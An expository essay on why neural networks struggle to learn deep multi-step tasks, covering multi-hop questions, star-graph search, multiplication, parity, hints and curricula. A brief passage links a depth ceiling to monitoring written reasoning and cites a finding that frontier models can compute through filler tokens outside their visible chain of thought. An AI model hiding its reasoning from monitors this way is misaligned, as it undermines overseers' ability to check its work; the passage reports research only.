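"Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?" is called a two-hop question because a model has to find Jennifer's teacher and then that person's instructor. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on questions with two, three and four hops. They invented 500 people in five levels and linked each person to random people in the next level through 20 relations, such as teacher, advisor and employer. The training data contained every individual fact and a random selection of questions with their answers. The test questions were new combinations of the same facts.

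Models with 12 layers learned all three tasks in a single pass, but they needed far more training questions for each added hop.

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% |

The model's accuracy on new four-hop questions jumped from 6% with one million training questions to 100% with two million. The tenfold growth in required data per hop is a rough figure, because Yao and colleagues tried a limited set of training-set sizes, and none below 20,000 questions for two hops. In a smaller version of the task, with 250 people and 10 relations, the data needed grew four- or fivefold per hop. On that version, networks with up to 770 million parameters needed the same amounts of data as the small network.

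Each added hop lengthens the chain and multiplies the number of possible chains by 20. To separate these effects, Yao's team kept the four-hop task but allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops. This left 400 combinations of relations, as in the two-hop task, and the model learned the task from 20,000 questions. More hops therefore seem to require more data mainly because they increase the number of combinations. However, if the first two relations are always the same, the model could learn to go directly from the first person to the third, which would also shorten the chain.

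The number of layers mattered too. The researchers trained networks with two to five layers on the smaller version, using amounts of data that were enough for 12 layers. Accuracy on new questions was:

| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

Each hop required roughly one more layer, which fits what happens inside the 12-layer model. Yao and colleagues replaced the output of one layer with the corresponding output from a question that had a different first intermediate person, and measured how much less likely the right answer became. They then did the same for the later people in the chain. The first person mattered most in the first layer, the second in layers two and three, and the others in higher layers, so the model was looking up one person after another.

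They also proved that k hops need at least k/(8pdH) layers, where p is the numerical precision in bits, d the width and H the number of attention heads. The proof assumes that the tokens the model attends to do not depend on the person in the question, and it applies only to some sets of relations. The constant is also so small that, for a 16-bit network of the size they trained, the formula requires a second layer only beyond a million hops. The evidence that each hop needs another layer therefore comes from the experiment.

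Training probably stalls in two ways here. With too few questions, a network can overfit by memorising the training answers. With two million four-hop questions, training went through a plateau, and the parts of the network that find the first, second and third person all emerged at around step 17,000. They probably appeared together because none of them improves the answer much without the others.

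A curriculum largely removed this difficulty. Yao and colleagues trained a model on two-hop questions, then added three-hop and then four-hop ones, so that each stage built on lookups the model had already learned. The model learned the four-hop task from 100,000 four-hop questions and 132,000 shorter ones, whereas without the curriculum it needed two million four-hop questions. Mixing in the same shorter questions from the start did not reduce that number. Even with the curriculum, four hops took more data than three.

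### The star-graph task

A model can answer questions about people by using shortcuts or memorised answers. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) used a cleaner task, in which the model reads a new graph in every prompt. The graph is a star, with several branches of equal length from a central node. For example, the centre might be node 7 and the branches 7–2–9–4 and 7–5–1–8. The model reads the six connections in random order, then the centre and one endpoint, say 4. It has to name the first node on the path from 7 to 4, which is 2.

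All the branches look alike near the centre, so the model has to connect 4 to 9, 9 to 2 and 2 to 7, which takes three steps. A model that can follow only part of the branch does no better than picking a neighbour of the centre at random. Xu and colleagues trained each model on a single branch length and gave it only the correct final answer. They counted a length as learned if the model clearly beat guessing for at least one number of branches between two and ten.

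| Model | Training graphs | Most steps learned |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 8 layers, from scratch | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | None (three solved examples in the prompt) | 7 |

OpenAI did not offer training of GPT-5.4, so the researchers gave it examples in the prompt instead and tested it with its hidden reasoning switched off. It was far from reliable at the longer lengths, averaging 0.82 at five steps and 0.63 at six on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

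Graph size does not explain the limit. GPT-4o failed on a graph with two branches of six steps, which has 13 nodes, but solved graphs with ten branches of three steps, which have 31. Too few layers does not explain the small transformer's failure either, since versions with 16 and 32 layers also learned three steps and failed at four, as did versions with more attention heads or greater width.

The small transformer's training had two stages. It first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which brought its accuracy to the level of guessing among the neighbours. In the second stage, accuracy jumped to nearly 100% in some runs and stayed at the guessing level in others. The failed runs sat on a plateau and then overfitted by memorising their training graphs, so the training loss kept falling while the loss on new graphs rose. The larger models' training curves had the same two stages.

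The pattern of successes also suggests that chance played a part. At five steps, GPT-4o learned the task with two, three, five and ten branches but not with four. The larger Qwen 3 model learned it with four and five branches but not with two or three. If these models lacked the capacity for five steps, they should not solve a larger graph and fail on a smaller one. It seems more likely that each training run had some chance of finding the strategy, and this chance fell quickly as the branches got longer.

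### Discovering a strategy and executing it

Xu and colleagues also tested models on longer branches than those in their training data. Models trained on five steps scored well above chance on up to eight, although models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. A model may therefore be able to execute a longer chain of steps on a new problem than it can discover in training, when only final answers guide the search for parameters that carry out the strategy.

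This result shows that the models trained on six steps were at an effective local minimum. Training on five steps finds parameters that let the same network solve many six-step problems, but training directly on six steps does not. It is usually much harder to tell whether a network fails because training missed a solution or because the network lacks the capacity for one.

Execution also has a limit. When the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was given branches longer than those it had trained on, 95% of its errors were nodes on the correct branch but in the wrong position. In the example above, it might answer 9 instead of 2. We would expect this if the model traces the branch backwards from the endpoint and runs out of steps. The small transformer's attention also suggests backward tracing. When it had learned to solve graphs with three or more branches, it attended mostly to the correct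 branch, with lower layers attending to the endpoint and higher layers to nodes nearer the centre.

The task became much easier when the models could write out the path. Xu's team trained them to list the nodes from the endpoint back to the centre, and all the Qwen models solved branches of 20 steps after about 20 training updates. The team then trained the small transformer to write its steps and gradually removed them from its training answers. It could then solve six steps in a single pass on graphs with two branches, twice as many as it had learned directly. It still failed at four steps on graphs with more branches.

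This is better evidence for the Abstractions Harder Hypothesis than the old experiments with added layers, because here the network stays the same and only the target depth changes. But Xu and colleagues used a fixed number of training graphs for each model, and Yao's results suggest that each extra step can multiply the data required. A fixed amount of data would produce a ceiling even without an absolute limit. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more data might raise the ceiling, but think it unlikely to be enough, partly because performance falls so abruptly from perfect to guessing. Yao's models changed just as abruptly but succeeded when they had twice as much data.

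### Training on short and long searches together

In a related experiment, small transformers learned much longer searches. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained a model to take a graph of one-way connections, a start and a goal, and name the next node on a path to the goal. They measured difficulty by the lookahead, the number of steps the model must search ahead to avoid a wrong turn. Lookaheads from 1 to 20 were equally common in the training data. A six-layer network learned to solve new problems at all these lookaheads almost perfectly in a single pass.

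Having enough problems of every length in the training data mattered. In ordinary random graphs the lookahead is usually one or two, and a network trained on these did badly even at five steps. In a balanced mixture, short problems give a strong gradient signal, and a network that solves them needs only one more round of the same computation to solve slightly longer ones. A training set that contains only five-step problems lacks this gradual progression.

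Saparov and colleagues analyzed how the trained network searched. For each node, it stores the set of nodes that can be reached from that node, and each layer merges these sets. If one path leads from 1 to 3 and another from 3 to 5, the network records that 5 can be reached from 1. The distance covered can double with every layer, so five layers are enough for 32 steps. In Yao's task, the model looked up only one person per stage, so the target depth grows faster with the length of the chain.

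Ma and Sojoudi (2026) confirm in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that capacity is not the obstacle. They constructed k-layer transformers that look ahead 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps while searching a graph, which is 33 steps for eight layers. In these transformers, each token can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, which standard language models do not allow. A standard model could still trace a branch backwards one step at a time, and 32 layers should be plenty for four steps.

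Mixing lengths may not be the only reason Saparov's results differ from Xu's. Saparov's network could also attend in both directions, and it trained on 883 million examples generated during training, so it had no fixed set of graphs to memorise. Mixing lengths was enough in this experiment, whereas Yao's models benefited only when the shorter questions came first. Perhaps the order matters only when data are scarce.

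Execution was limited here too. A network trained on lookaheads of up to 12 steps also solved problems with 13 and 14 steps, but no longer ones. The researchers explain that it had more layers than it needed for 12 steps, so training did not push it to merge the largest sets available at each layer.

With eight layers and 236 million examples, the share of training runs that succeeded fell to almost zero as the graphs grew. When Saparov and colleagues made the networks larger, the loss reached about 1 sooner but did not drop below it any sooner. They call this state a local minimum, but some runs left it after longer training, so it was more likely a plateau. Writing out the search reduced the number of layers needed, because written steps can shorten the chain in each pass. Larger graphs remained harder to learn, because the network still has to find the relevant connection in a long list.

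*Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) reports that pretrained models also learned to reason further in a single pass when they were trained on synthetic problems with a curriculum than without one. With equal computing power, the curriculum also led to better results on 11 natural-language benchmarks. The largest gains were in multi-step deduction, where the small model Qwen3-1.7B gained 14.3 points at a lookahead of 48. The benefit has a limit, as the title indicates, but the depth ceiling depends at least partly on how the training examples are arranged.

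### When many hops become one

A long chain can be easy to learn from final answers alone, as in the memorised graph of Noroozizadeh and colleagues mentioned earlier. This graph is also a star, but the model stores it in its weights instead of reading a new graph in each prompt. The model trains on all the individual connections and on questions about 75% of the endpoints, and is tested on questions about the rest. On graphs with up to 50,000 nodes and paths of 6 to 10 hops, transformers found the first node of unseen paths far more often than chance, and in some cases always. They succeeded even when trained only on the first node, without help from the later nodes. When the same kind of graph appeared in the prompt, the models failed even on tiny examples.

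Associative memory is one of two ways a model could memorise a graph. Every node has an arbitrary embedding, and a table in the weights records which pairs are connected. To find the start of a ten-hop path, the model would need ten lookups in a row. Nearly all wrong combinations of lookups have an equally high loss, so the gradient would give little information, much as with parity.

In geometric memory, nodes that are close in the graph have similar embeddings. Suppose a graph has two paths whose first nodes have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an endpoint has the embedding (0.9, 0.1). Multiplying matching numbers and adding them up gives the endpoint a similarity of 0.9 to one first node and 0.1 to the other. To answer a ten-hop question, the model only has to pick the larger number.

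An intuitive explanation is that learning the connection between A and B makes their embeddings more alike, and learning the connection between B and C does the same for B and C, so A and C become similar although they never occurred together. The geometry does appear when the model trains only on individual connections, with no questions about paths. But it is unclear why training produces the geometry rather than the table, since both fit the data. In tiny graphs, gradient descent could build the table in two steps, while the geometry took about 100.

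When Noroozizadeh's team froze the embeddings, the models failed at path-finding. Frozen embeddings cannot move towards their neighbours, which leaves the network with the table and the ten-fold lookup. Whether learning stalls therefore depends on how the network stores its knowledge as well as on the length of the path. The team attributes the stall to a missing gradient signal, but did not measure that signal directly.

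Yao's models also stored their facts in the weights, but extra hops still made the task harder for them. The structure of the facts probably explains the difference. All the nodes on one path of a star share a property, which path they are on, and an embedding can store it directly. The people in Yao's data had 20 random links each, so no simple notion of closeness identifies the employer of someone's advisor's teacher. Geometric memory can reduce target depth if the knowledge has a suitable overall structure. Many human concepts might have one, and a learner could then reduce the depth of a problem without a teacher, just by becoming familiar with the facts.

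### Recalling facts without written steps

Language models often struggle to combine newly learned facts in a single pass. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught invented facts to models, including GPT-4o, and asked questions that required combining two facts. The models failed when both facts were new, but could succeed when one came from their original training. Whether a model can use a fact as an intermediate step thus seems to depend on how it learned that fact.

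More recent models can combine several natural facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died (86, so radon), and required an immediate answer. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions correctly, while the much older GPT-4 answered 9.7% and 3.9%. All the models were at or near chance on four hops. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning completely and counted any response that returned reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that Gemini's scores are too high, because the service that ran the model may sometimes have omitted the reasoning from its responses.

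Scores fell faster as hops were added than they would if each hop succeeded independently with the same probability. In that case, 60% on two hops would imply about 46% on three and 36% on four. Chaining the hops does not seem to be the main problem, because Anthropic's Opus 4.5 answered three-hop questions perfectly and more than 75% of four-hop questions when the prompt contained tables of the necessary facts and repeated the problem. The faster drop may occur because a model can only use an intermediate answer if a later layer can recall the next fact.

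Gemini's score on three-hop questions also rose from 18% to 34% when Greenblatt added filler text, the numbers from 1 to 300, after the question. Extra tokens do not add layers, so they cannot lengthen the chain of dependent steps. But they give the model more places to compute in parallel, for example to look up several candidates at once. A shortage of layers was therefore not the only cause of the failures without the extra tokens.

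Xu and colleagues infer that if the depth ceiling applies to other kinds of reasoning, models may have to write out complex reasoning, which would make monitoring what they write more useful. But *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that frontier models can already use filler tokens for computation that does not appear in their written reasoning.

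## Learning the same task with and without hints

Bengio expected a learner working alone to miss concepts that it could easily learn if someone pointed out the intermediate ideas. Researchers can test a version of this by training the same network twice, once on final answers alone and once with hints about an intermediate result.

### The argument from hints

If only the second run succeeds, there seems to be a simple argument that the first one got stuck:

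1. With hints, the network reaches a low error on new examples, so some setting of its parameters solves the task.
2. Without hints, the same network ends with a much higher error after training on the same examples.
3. Since the network can represent the solution, the unaided training must have failed to find it.

The argument only works if the network gets no hints at test time. A language model that writes out its steps at test time makes many passes instead of one, so its success doesn't show that a single pass could solve the task.

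The third step is the weak point, because a hint also adds information. Suppose a network sees 100 answers and thousands of different rules fit all of them. Training could settle on a wrong rule because the examples didn't single out the right one, not because the search failed. Hints may help only by ruling out wrong rules. Teaching also helps people in this way, whether or not they would have got stuck alone.

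One way to answer this objection is to train the network without hints on an endless supply of fresh examples, which would eventually exclude every wrong rule. The other is to show that a different method can find the rule from the same answers, which would mean the answers contained enough information.

### The Pentomino experiment

Gülçehre and Bengio (2016) describe an experiment of this kind in *Knowledge Matters*, first posted in 2013. Each image has 64 × 64 black or white pixels and contains three small shapes, similar to Tetris pieces, of ten possible types. Each shape has one of four rotations and one of two sizes, and sits inside one of 64 square blocks. The network has to classify whether all three shapes are of the same type, so guessing gives an error of 50%.

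The structured network has two parts. The first applies the same small network to every block and produces 11 numbers for each, enough to represent the ten types and "empty". The second takes all 704 numbers and gives the yes-or-no answer. With hints, the first part trains on the correct label for every block, and then the second part trains on the answers. Without hints, both parts train together on the answers alone.

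The table shows the error on new images, with the training error in brackets.

| Method | 20,000 images | 40,000 images | 80,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 49.3% (26.5%) | 49.9% (33.2%) | 50.1% (27.2%) |
| Convolutional network with maxout units | 49.5% (14.5%) | 50.1% (0%) | 44.6% (0%) |
| Structured network without hints | 48.6% (0%) | 36.0% (0%) | 12.4% (0%) |
| Structured network with hints | 30.7% (0.2%) | 3.1% (0%) | 0.01% (0%) |

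A maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. Decision trees, support vector machines and networks with unsupervised pre-training also had errors near 50%. The best unstructured method, a network with another unusual type of unit, had an error of about 32% with 80,000 images. Enlarging the structured network and tuning it extensively reduced its error without hints to 6.7%.

Several of these networks fit every training image and still did no better than chance on new ones. Their training loss could go no lower, so they were stuck only in Bengio's sense, which concerns the expected error on new examples. The structured network's error fell quickly as the number of images grew, as we would expect from ordinary overfitting. From these results alone, the hints might only have made up for a shortage of data.

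Gülçehre and Bengio therefore trained the structured network without hints on newly generated images, with no repeats. After 1,046,000 images its error was still 27.5%. They take this as evidence of an optimisation problem, but the run may have been too short. The network that reached 12.4% error was trained on its 80,000 images twenty times, or 1.6 million views.

The yes-or-no answers contained enough information, at least for a learner given the rules for building the images. Ten types, four rotations and two sizes give only 80 possible patterns for a block. Every image with the answer "yes" shows three patterns of the same type. A simple program could link the patterns that occur together in these images until they form ten groups of eight. I estimate that a few hundred such images would usually be enough, and the network's set of 40,000 included about 20,000 of them.

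The best evidence that the search caused the failure comes from a run in which the hints stopped early. Gülçehre and Bengio trained the structured network with hints for a single pass through 40,000 images, after which its error on new images was 39%. They then continued training on the yes-or-no answers alone. After 18 passes, the error was zero on both the training images and new ones. The same network did clearly worse when it started from random weights and trained on the answers for 61 passes. After the first pass, the two runs used the same data and the same loss, and differed only in their starting weights.

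### How much depended on the training method

The structured network standardises each of the 704 numbers passed between its two parts, much as batch normalisation does. Without this step, the network could not even fit the training images, with or without hints.

A rough calculation suggests why. Only three of the 64 blocks contain a shape, so a particular type of shape appears in a particular block in about 0.5% of images. A number that is 1 in those images and 0 in all others has a standard deviation of about 0.07. Standardisation divides the number by its standard deviation, which raises the 1s to about 15, so the second part of the network receives a much stronger signal.

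Gülçehre and Bengio suspected that the task is hard because it combines two non-linear steps, recognising the shapes and comparing them. They tested simpler versions in which the network received symbols instead of pixels. When each block was labelled with its type, a network with one hidden layer learned the task perfectly within a few passes. In another version, each block had one of 80 symbols, one for every combination of type, rotation and size, so the network had to learn which symbols stood for the same type. A network with maxout units stayed at chance for about 120 passes, a plateau that could have been mistaken for a local minimum, before improving and eventually solving the task.

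Another version used the same 80 symbols but counted two shapes as the same only if their symbols were identical. This makes the target shallower by removing the step of grouping symbols by type. Yet a network with two hidden layers did about equally well on both versions, with 25.8% error without the grouping step and 22.5% with it. The difficulty seems to have depended on the number of possible combinations and hardly at all on the target's depth.

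Five years after the first posting, better training methods had made hints unnecessary. In *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, Ramapuram and Webb (2018) trained an ordinary five-layer network with batch normalisation, well-scaled starting weights, a smoother variant of ReLU and the Adam optimiser. It had 98.5% fewer parameters than the original structured network, and its error was 1% with the same 80,000 images and zero with 486,000. When they rebuilt the original network and trained it for more than 1,000 passes through the data, it also made progress without hints.

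Ramapuram and Webb then proposed a harder task, All-Pairs, in which a network must decide whether the symbols in an image can be sorted into matching pairs. With eight symbols of four types, none of the standard networks exceeded 92% accuracy after 100 million examples. Their network, which adds up evidence for each type of symbol across the image, reached 100% without hints. A suitable architecture can therefore partly replace hints, although it also reflects what its designers know about the task.

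### Multiplication

Multiplication gives a clearer view of what a hint supplies. To multiply 47 by 86, we can work through the columns from the right:

- Units: 7 × 6 = 42, so write 2 and carry 4.
- Tens: 4 × 6 + 7 × 8 = 80, plus the carry makes 84, so write 4 and carry 8.
- Hundreds: 4 × 8 = 32, plus the carry makes 40, so write 0 and carry 4.

The result is 4,042. The running totals 42, 84 and 40 contain everything that has to pass from one column to the next. For two four-digit numbers, a middle digit of the answer depends on up to four products and on every column to its right.

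Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. With ordinary training it got only about 1% of the products completely right, although about 81% of individual digits were correct. It quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the third lowest, but never the four in between. Training for 60 passes over the data instead of 13 made no difference, nor did using 12 layers.

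The same two-layer network succeeded with either of two kinds of help. In one version, the training examples at first included the written calculation, and the researchers deleted eight tokens from its beginning after each pass through the training data until only the question and the answer remained. The final model got every test product right, using one pass through the network per digit. In the other version, Bai's team trained the network without written calculations but added an auxiliary loss, which rewarded it when the running total for each column could be computed from its second layer with a linear formula. This model reached 99% accuracy.

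These results satisfy the first two steps of the argument from hints. Two layers are enough to solve the task, so the ordinary network did not fail for lack of depth. Bai and colleagues found that the first layer of the successful model multiplies pairs of digits and stores the products at different positions, and the second layer collects the products it needs. They say that ordinary training ends at a local optimum, citing as evidence that the loss stops falling and the model lacks the necessary connections between digits. They did not measure curvature, so "effective local minimum" is the safer description.

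Bai and colleagues also conclude that a larger model does not help, but they cite another group's model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95% after ordinary training. It is unclear whether size, data or something else made the difference. A small change in how the problem is written can also replace the hint. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a six-layer transformer on a million products of four-digit numbers, chosen so that problems with many carries were common. When they put a space between all the digits, the model got 89%, 80% and 78% of products right in three runs. Without the spaces, it got 1% in a single run.

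The spaces contain no information about multiplication. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that the spaces help because a transformer predicts each token from its state at the previous position. Without spaces, the state at each digit must both represent that digit and predict the next one, while a space leaves a position free for the prediction. They found that the model does store the carry at the spaces. They have not yet tested other explanations, such as the extra positions giving the model more room to compute.

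*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) rejects the view that multiplication is hard because distant digits affect one another. Wei writes two binary numbers as a grid containing the product of each digit of one number with each digit of the other. For 3 × 3, which is 11 × 11 in binary, all four cells contain a 1. These 1s move diagonally to the edge of the grid, where they add up to 1, 2 and 1. Carrying then turns these sums into 1001, the binary form of 9. At every step, each cell interacts only with its neighbours.

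Wei trained a cellular automaton with only 321 parameters, a network that repeatedly applies the same local rule to every cell. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 binary digits, it multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 digits without error in the tests. A transformer on the same grid learned the individual steps perfectly but failed when it had to apply them repeatedly.

This supports Wei's claim that the long-range dependency comes from writing the problem as a single line of text. But it doesn't show that a network can learn multiplication without help. The grid already contains the partial products, and the automaton was trained to predict the correct next state from random intermediate states, which amounts to a hint at every step. With these hints, the automaton only had to learn one step at a time, and it could then multiply two 4,096-digit numbers by running 4,106 steps in sequence.

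### Curricula

A curriculum also guides the learner, but through the choice and order of examples. Bengio and three colleagues proposed in 2009 that it works like a *continuation method*, which first minimises a smoothed version of the loss that has a single minimum, then gradually changes this version into the real loss while tracking the minimum as it moves. Easy examples would give the learner the smooth version, and harder ones would add the details. Bengio relates this to shaping, which is training animals through a series of easier tasks, and to an experiment in which people teaching a concept to a robot began with easy examples.

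On ordinary image recognition, the order of examples matters little. In 2021, Xiaoxia Wu, Ethan Dyer and Behnam Neyshabur compared many orderings on standard image datasets and found that going from easy to hard was hardly better than a random order, except when training time was short or some labels were wrong. We would expect this if most images already give a useful gradient signal, because a curriculum then has no barrier to remove. The large gains from curricula came on tasks with a barrier, such as the four-hop questions of Yao and colleagues.

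Even on these tasks, the learner may need easier examples, but not in a particular order. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary ReLU network on the parity of half the input bits, with 10% of the answers wrong. At first the network also received hints as extra inputs: the parity of the first relevant bit, of the first two, and so on. The researchers then set the hints to zero one by one, and tested the network with all of them at zero. It learned the parity, while a network without hints failed. A network trained on a random mixture of all the stages, from full hints to none, also succeeded. Saparov and colleagues' networks likewise learned graph search from a mixture of short and long problems.

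### Written steps and parity

Parity is the best example for the argument from hints, because Gaussian elimination can find the relevant bits from examples labeled only with the answer. A hint provides the same information in a form that doesn't cancel out when gradient descent averages over the examples.

In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) compute parity through a tree of pairs. If 16 of 30 bits matter, the first written steps are the parities of eight pairs of relevant bits, the next are the parities of pairs of those results, and so on until the last step gives the answer. Without these steps, the learner has to find the right 16 bits among about 145 million possible sets. With them, it has to find the right pair at each step, among fewer than 1,000 pairs of bits and earlier results. Every pair gives a gradient signal large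 enough to detect.

They proved that a one-layer transformer can learn the task in a single gradient step from slightly more than d² examples, where d is the number of input bits. During training, the model must receive the correct earlier steps when it predicts the next one. They also proved that the known limits on gradient methods without intermediate steps hold when training on a finite set of examples. Both results rest on simplifications. The transformer has a fixed function that turns the average of two bits into their parity, so it only has to learn which positions to attend to.

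In experiments with 64 bits, of which 32 mattered, a model trained only on answers stalled almost immediately. A model trained on written steps also failed to predict the answer when it had to build on its own earlier steps, including the wrong ones. It succeeded when the researchers supplied correct earlier steps, or when they blocked later steps until the earlier ones were reliable.

At test time, these models still write out their steps, so they do not satisfy the condition that the hints must be gone. Tsilivis and colleagues closed this gap with a proof for a similar one-layer transformer. Suppose that bits 3, 7 and 9 matter. The training has three phases:

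1. The model learns to write the parity of bit 3, then of bits 3 and 7, then of all three.
2. The researchers remove the first written step, so the position that used to give the parity of bit 3 must now give the parity of bits 3 and 7. It already uses bit 3 and only has to add bit 7.
3. They remove the second step as well, and the same position adds bit 9.

In each phase the model looks for one more bit, so it never has to search through all the sets. At the end it gives the parity in a single pass. The hint thus makes an otherwise infeasible task feasible for gradient methods that use only averages. The proof again relies on a built-in parity function and on suitable starting weights.

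If some of the answers are wrong, Gaussian elimination fails too. According to *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), the best known method for learning large parities from noisy answers takes time 2^(d/log d), up to constants in the exponent. With written steps, a simple algorithm finds the relevant bits in polynomial time, even if the steps contain errors and come from many writers who process the bits in different orders. With noisy answers, then, the hints help every known method, including those that look at individual examples.

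*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a much better guarantee for learning the parity of all the input bits with written steps than from answers alone. This is less conclusive than the lower bounds, because a weak guarantee does not prove that learning from answers alone fails.

Removing the steps can also change what a model has learned. Tsilivis and colleagues trained transformers to keep a running count. In one version, the model reads 25 numbers, adds each to the total and keeps only the remainder after division by 7. Training on answers alone failed, while training with all the written steps succeeded. Gradually removing the steps often worked, and the runs that failed stayed at chance.

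The successful models apparently found a shortcut that handles many inputs in parallel, rather than carrying out 25 steps in 25 layers. Among networks with the same number of parameters, wide ones with four layers succeeded more often than narrow ones with 25, and in some tasks a single layer was enough. The shortcut was less reliable than writing out the steps, since models using it often failed on sequences whose totals differed from those in training, which the models that wrote out their steps handled well. A learner may therefore use hints about a long procedure to get the right answers without learning the procedure itself.

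### The Guided Learning Hypothesis

Bengio's Guided Learning Hypothesis is that a human brain learns high-level abstractions much more easily if signals from other people act as hints. People can't copy synapses between brains, but they can talk about something they both perceive. Suppose two people look at the same scene, and one names an object. If the listener's brain tries to predict what it observes, including what other people say, it has to form internal features that predict the word. The word then works like a label for the higher levels of the brain. People can also describe things that are not present, such as a danger the listener has never faced.

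The experiments support the idea that a signal about an intermediate concept can help a learner succeed at a task that the same learner otherwise fails. In the Pentomino experiment, the benefit lasted after the signal was removed. The teacher doesn't need to order the lessons perfectly if the learner sees easier and harder cases together. In theory, Daniely's teachers can teach very deep concepts by only giving labels at many levels of difficulty.

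But people receive far fewer hints than these networks did. In a single pass, the Pentomino network received 2.56 million correct labels, one for each of the 64 blocks in each of 40,000 images. The multiplication model received the running total for every column of every product. Bengio describes communication between people as noisy and limited to very few bits. People may use each hint better because of what they already know, but none of the experiments tests how few hints are enough.

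They also don't show that people would get stuck without hints. Gülçehre and Bengio point out that people don't seem to need to be taught the types of shape to solve the Pentomino task. They attribute this to people's extensive knowledge of shapes, which may come from genes, experience or other people. Some of the networks' failures disappeared with better training methods or a different way of writing the problem, and a brain may have similar advantages. Parity-like tasks are the exception, but few natural concepts seem to resemble them.

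Bengio suggests that the effects of education on intelligence, and perhaps observations of children who grew up without human contact, could support the hypothesis. The objection about information applies even more strongly here, because teaching passes on knowledge that would take a person years to gather. We would expect teaching to help even if no learner ever got stuck. Children who grew up in isolation also lacked much more than hints. A better test would give two groups the same examples, enough to determine an unfamiliar concept, and briefly give one group labels for an intermediate idea. If the group without labels still failed after much longer practice, the labels would have done more than save time.

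The hypothesis also leaves open where the hints come from. In all of these experiments, they came from researchers who already knew how to solve the task. In Bengio's theory, a population discovers new abstractions by exchanging and recombining partial ideas, and no one has to know the full answer beforehand. One could test this by having a group of networks produce hints for one another from what each has learned alone. Gülçehre and Bengio describe this as their most ambitious open question.
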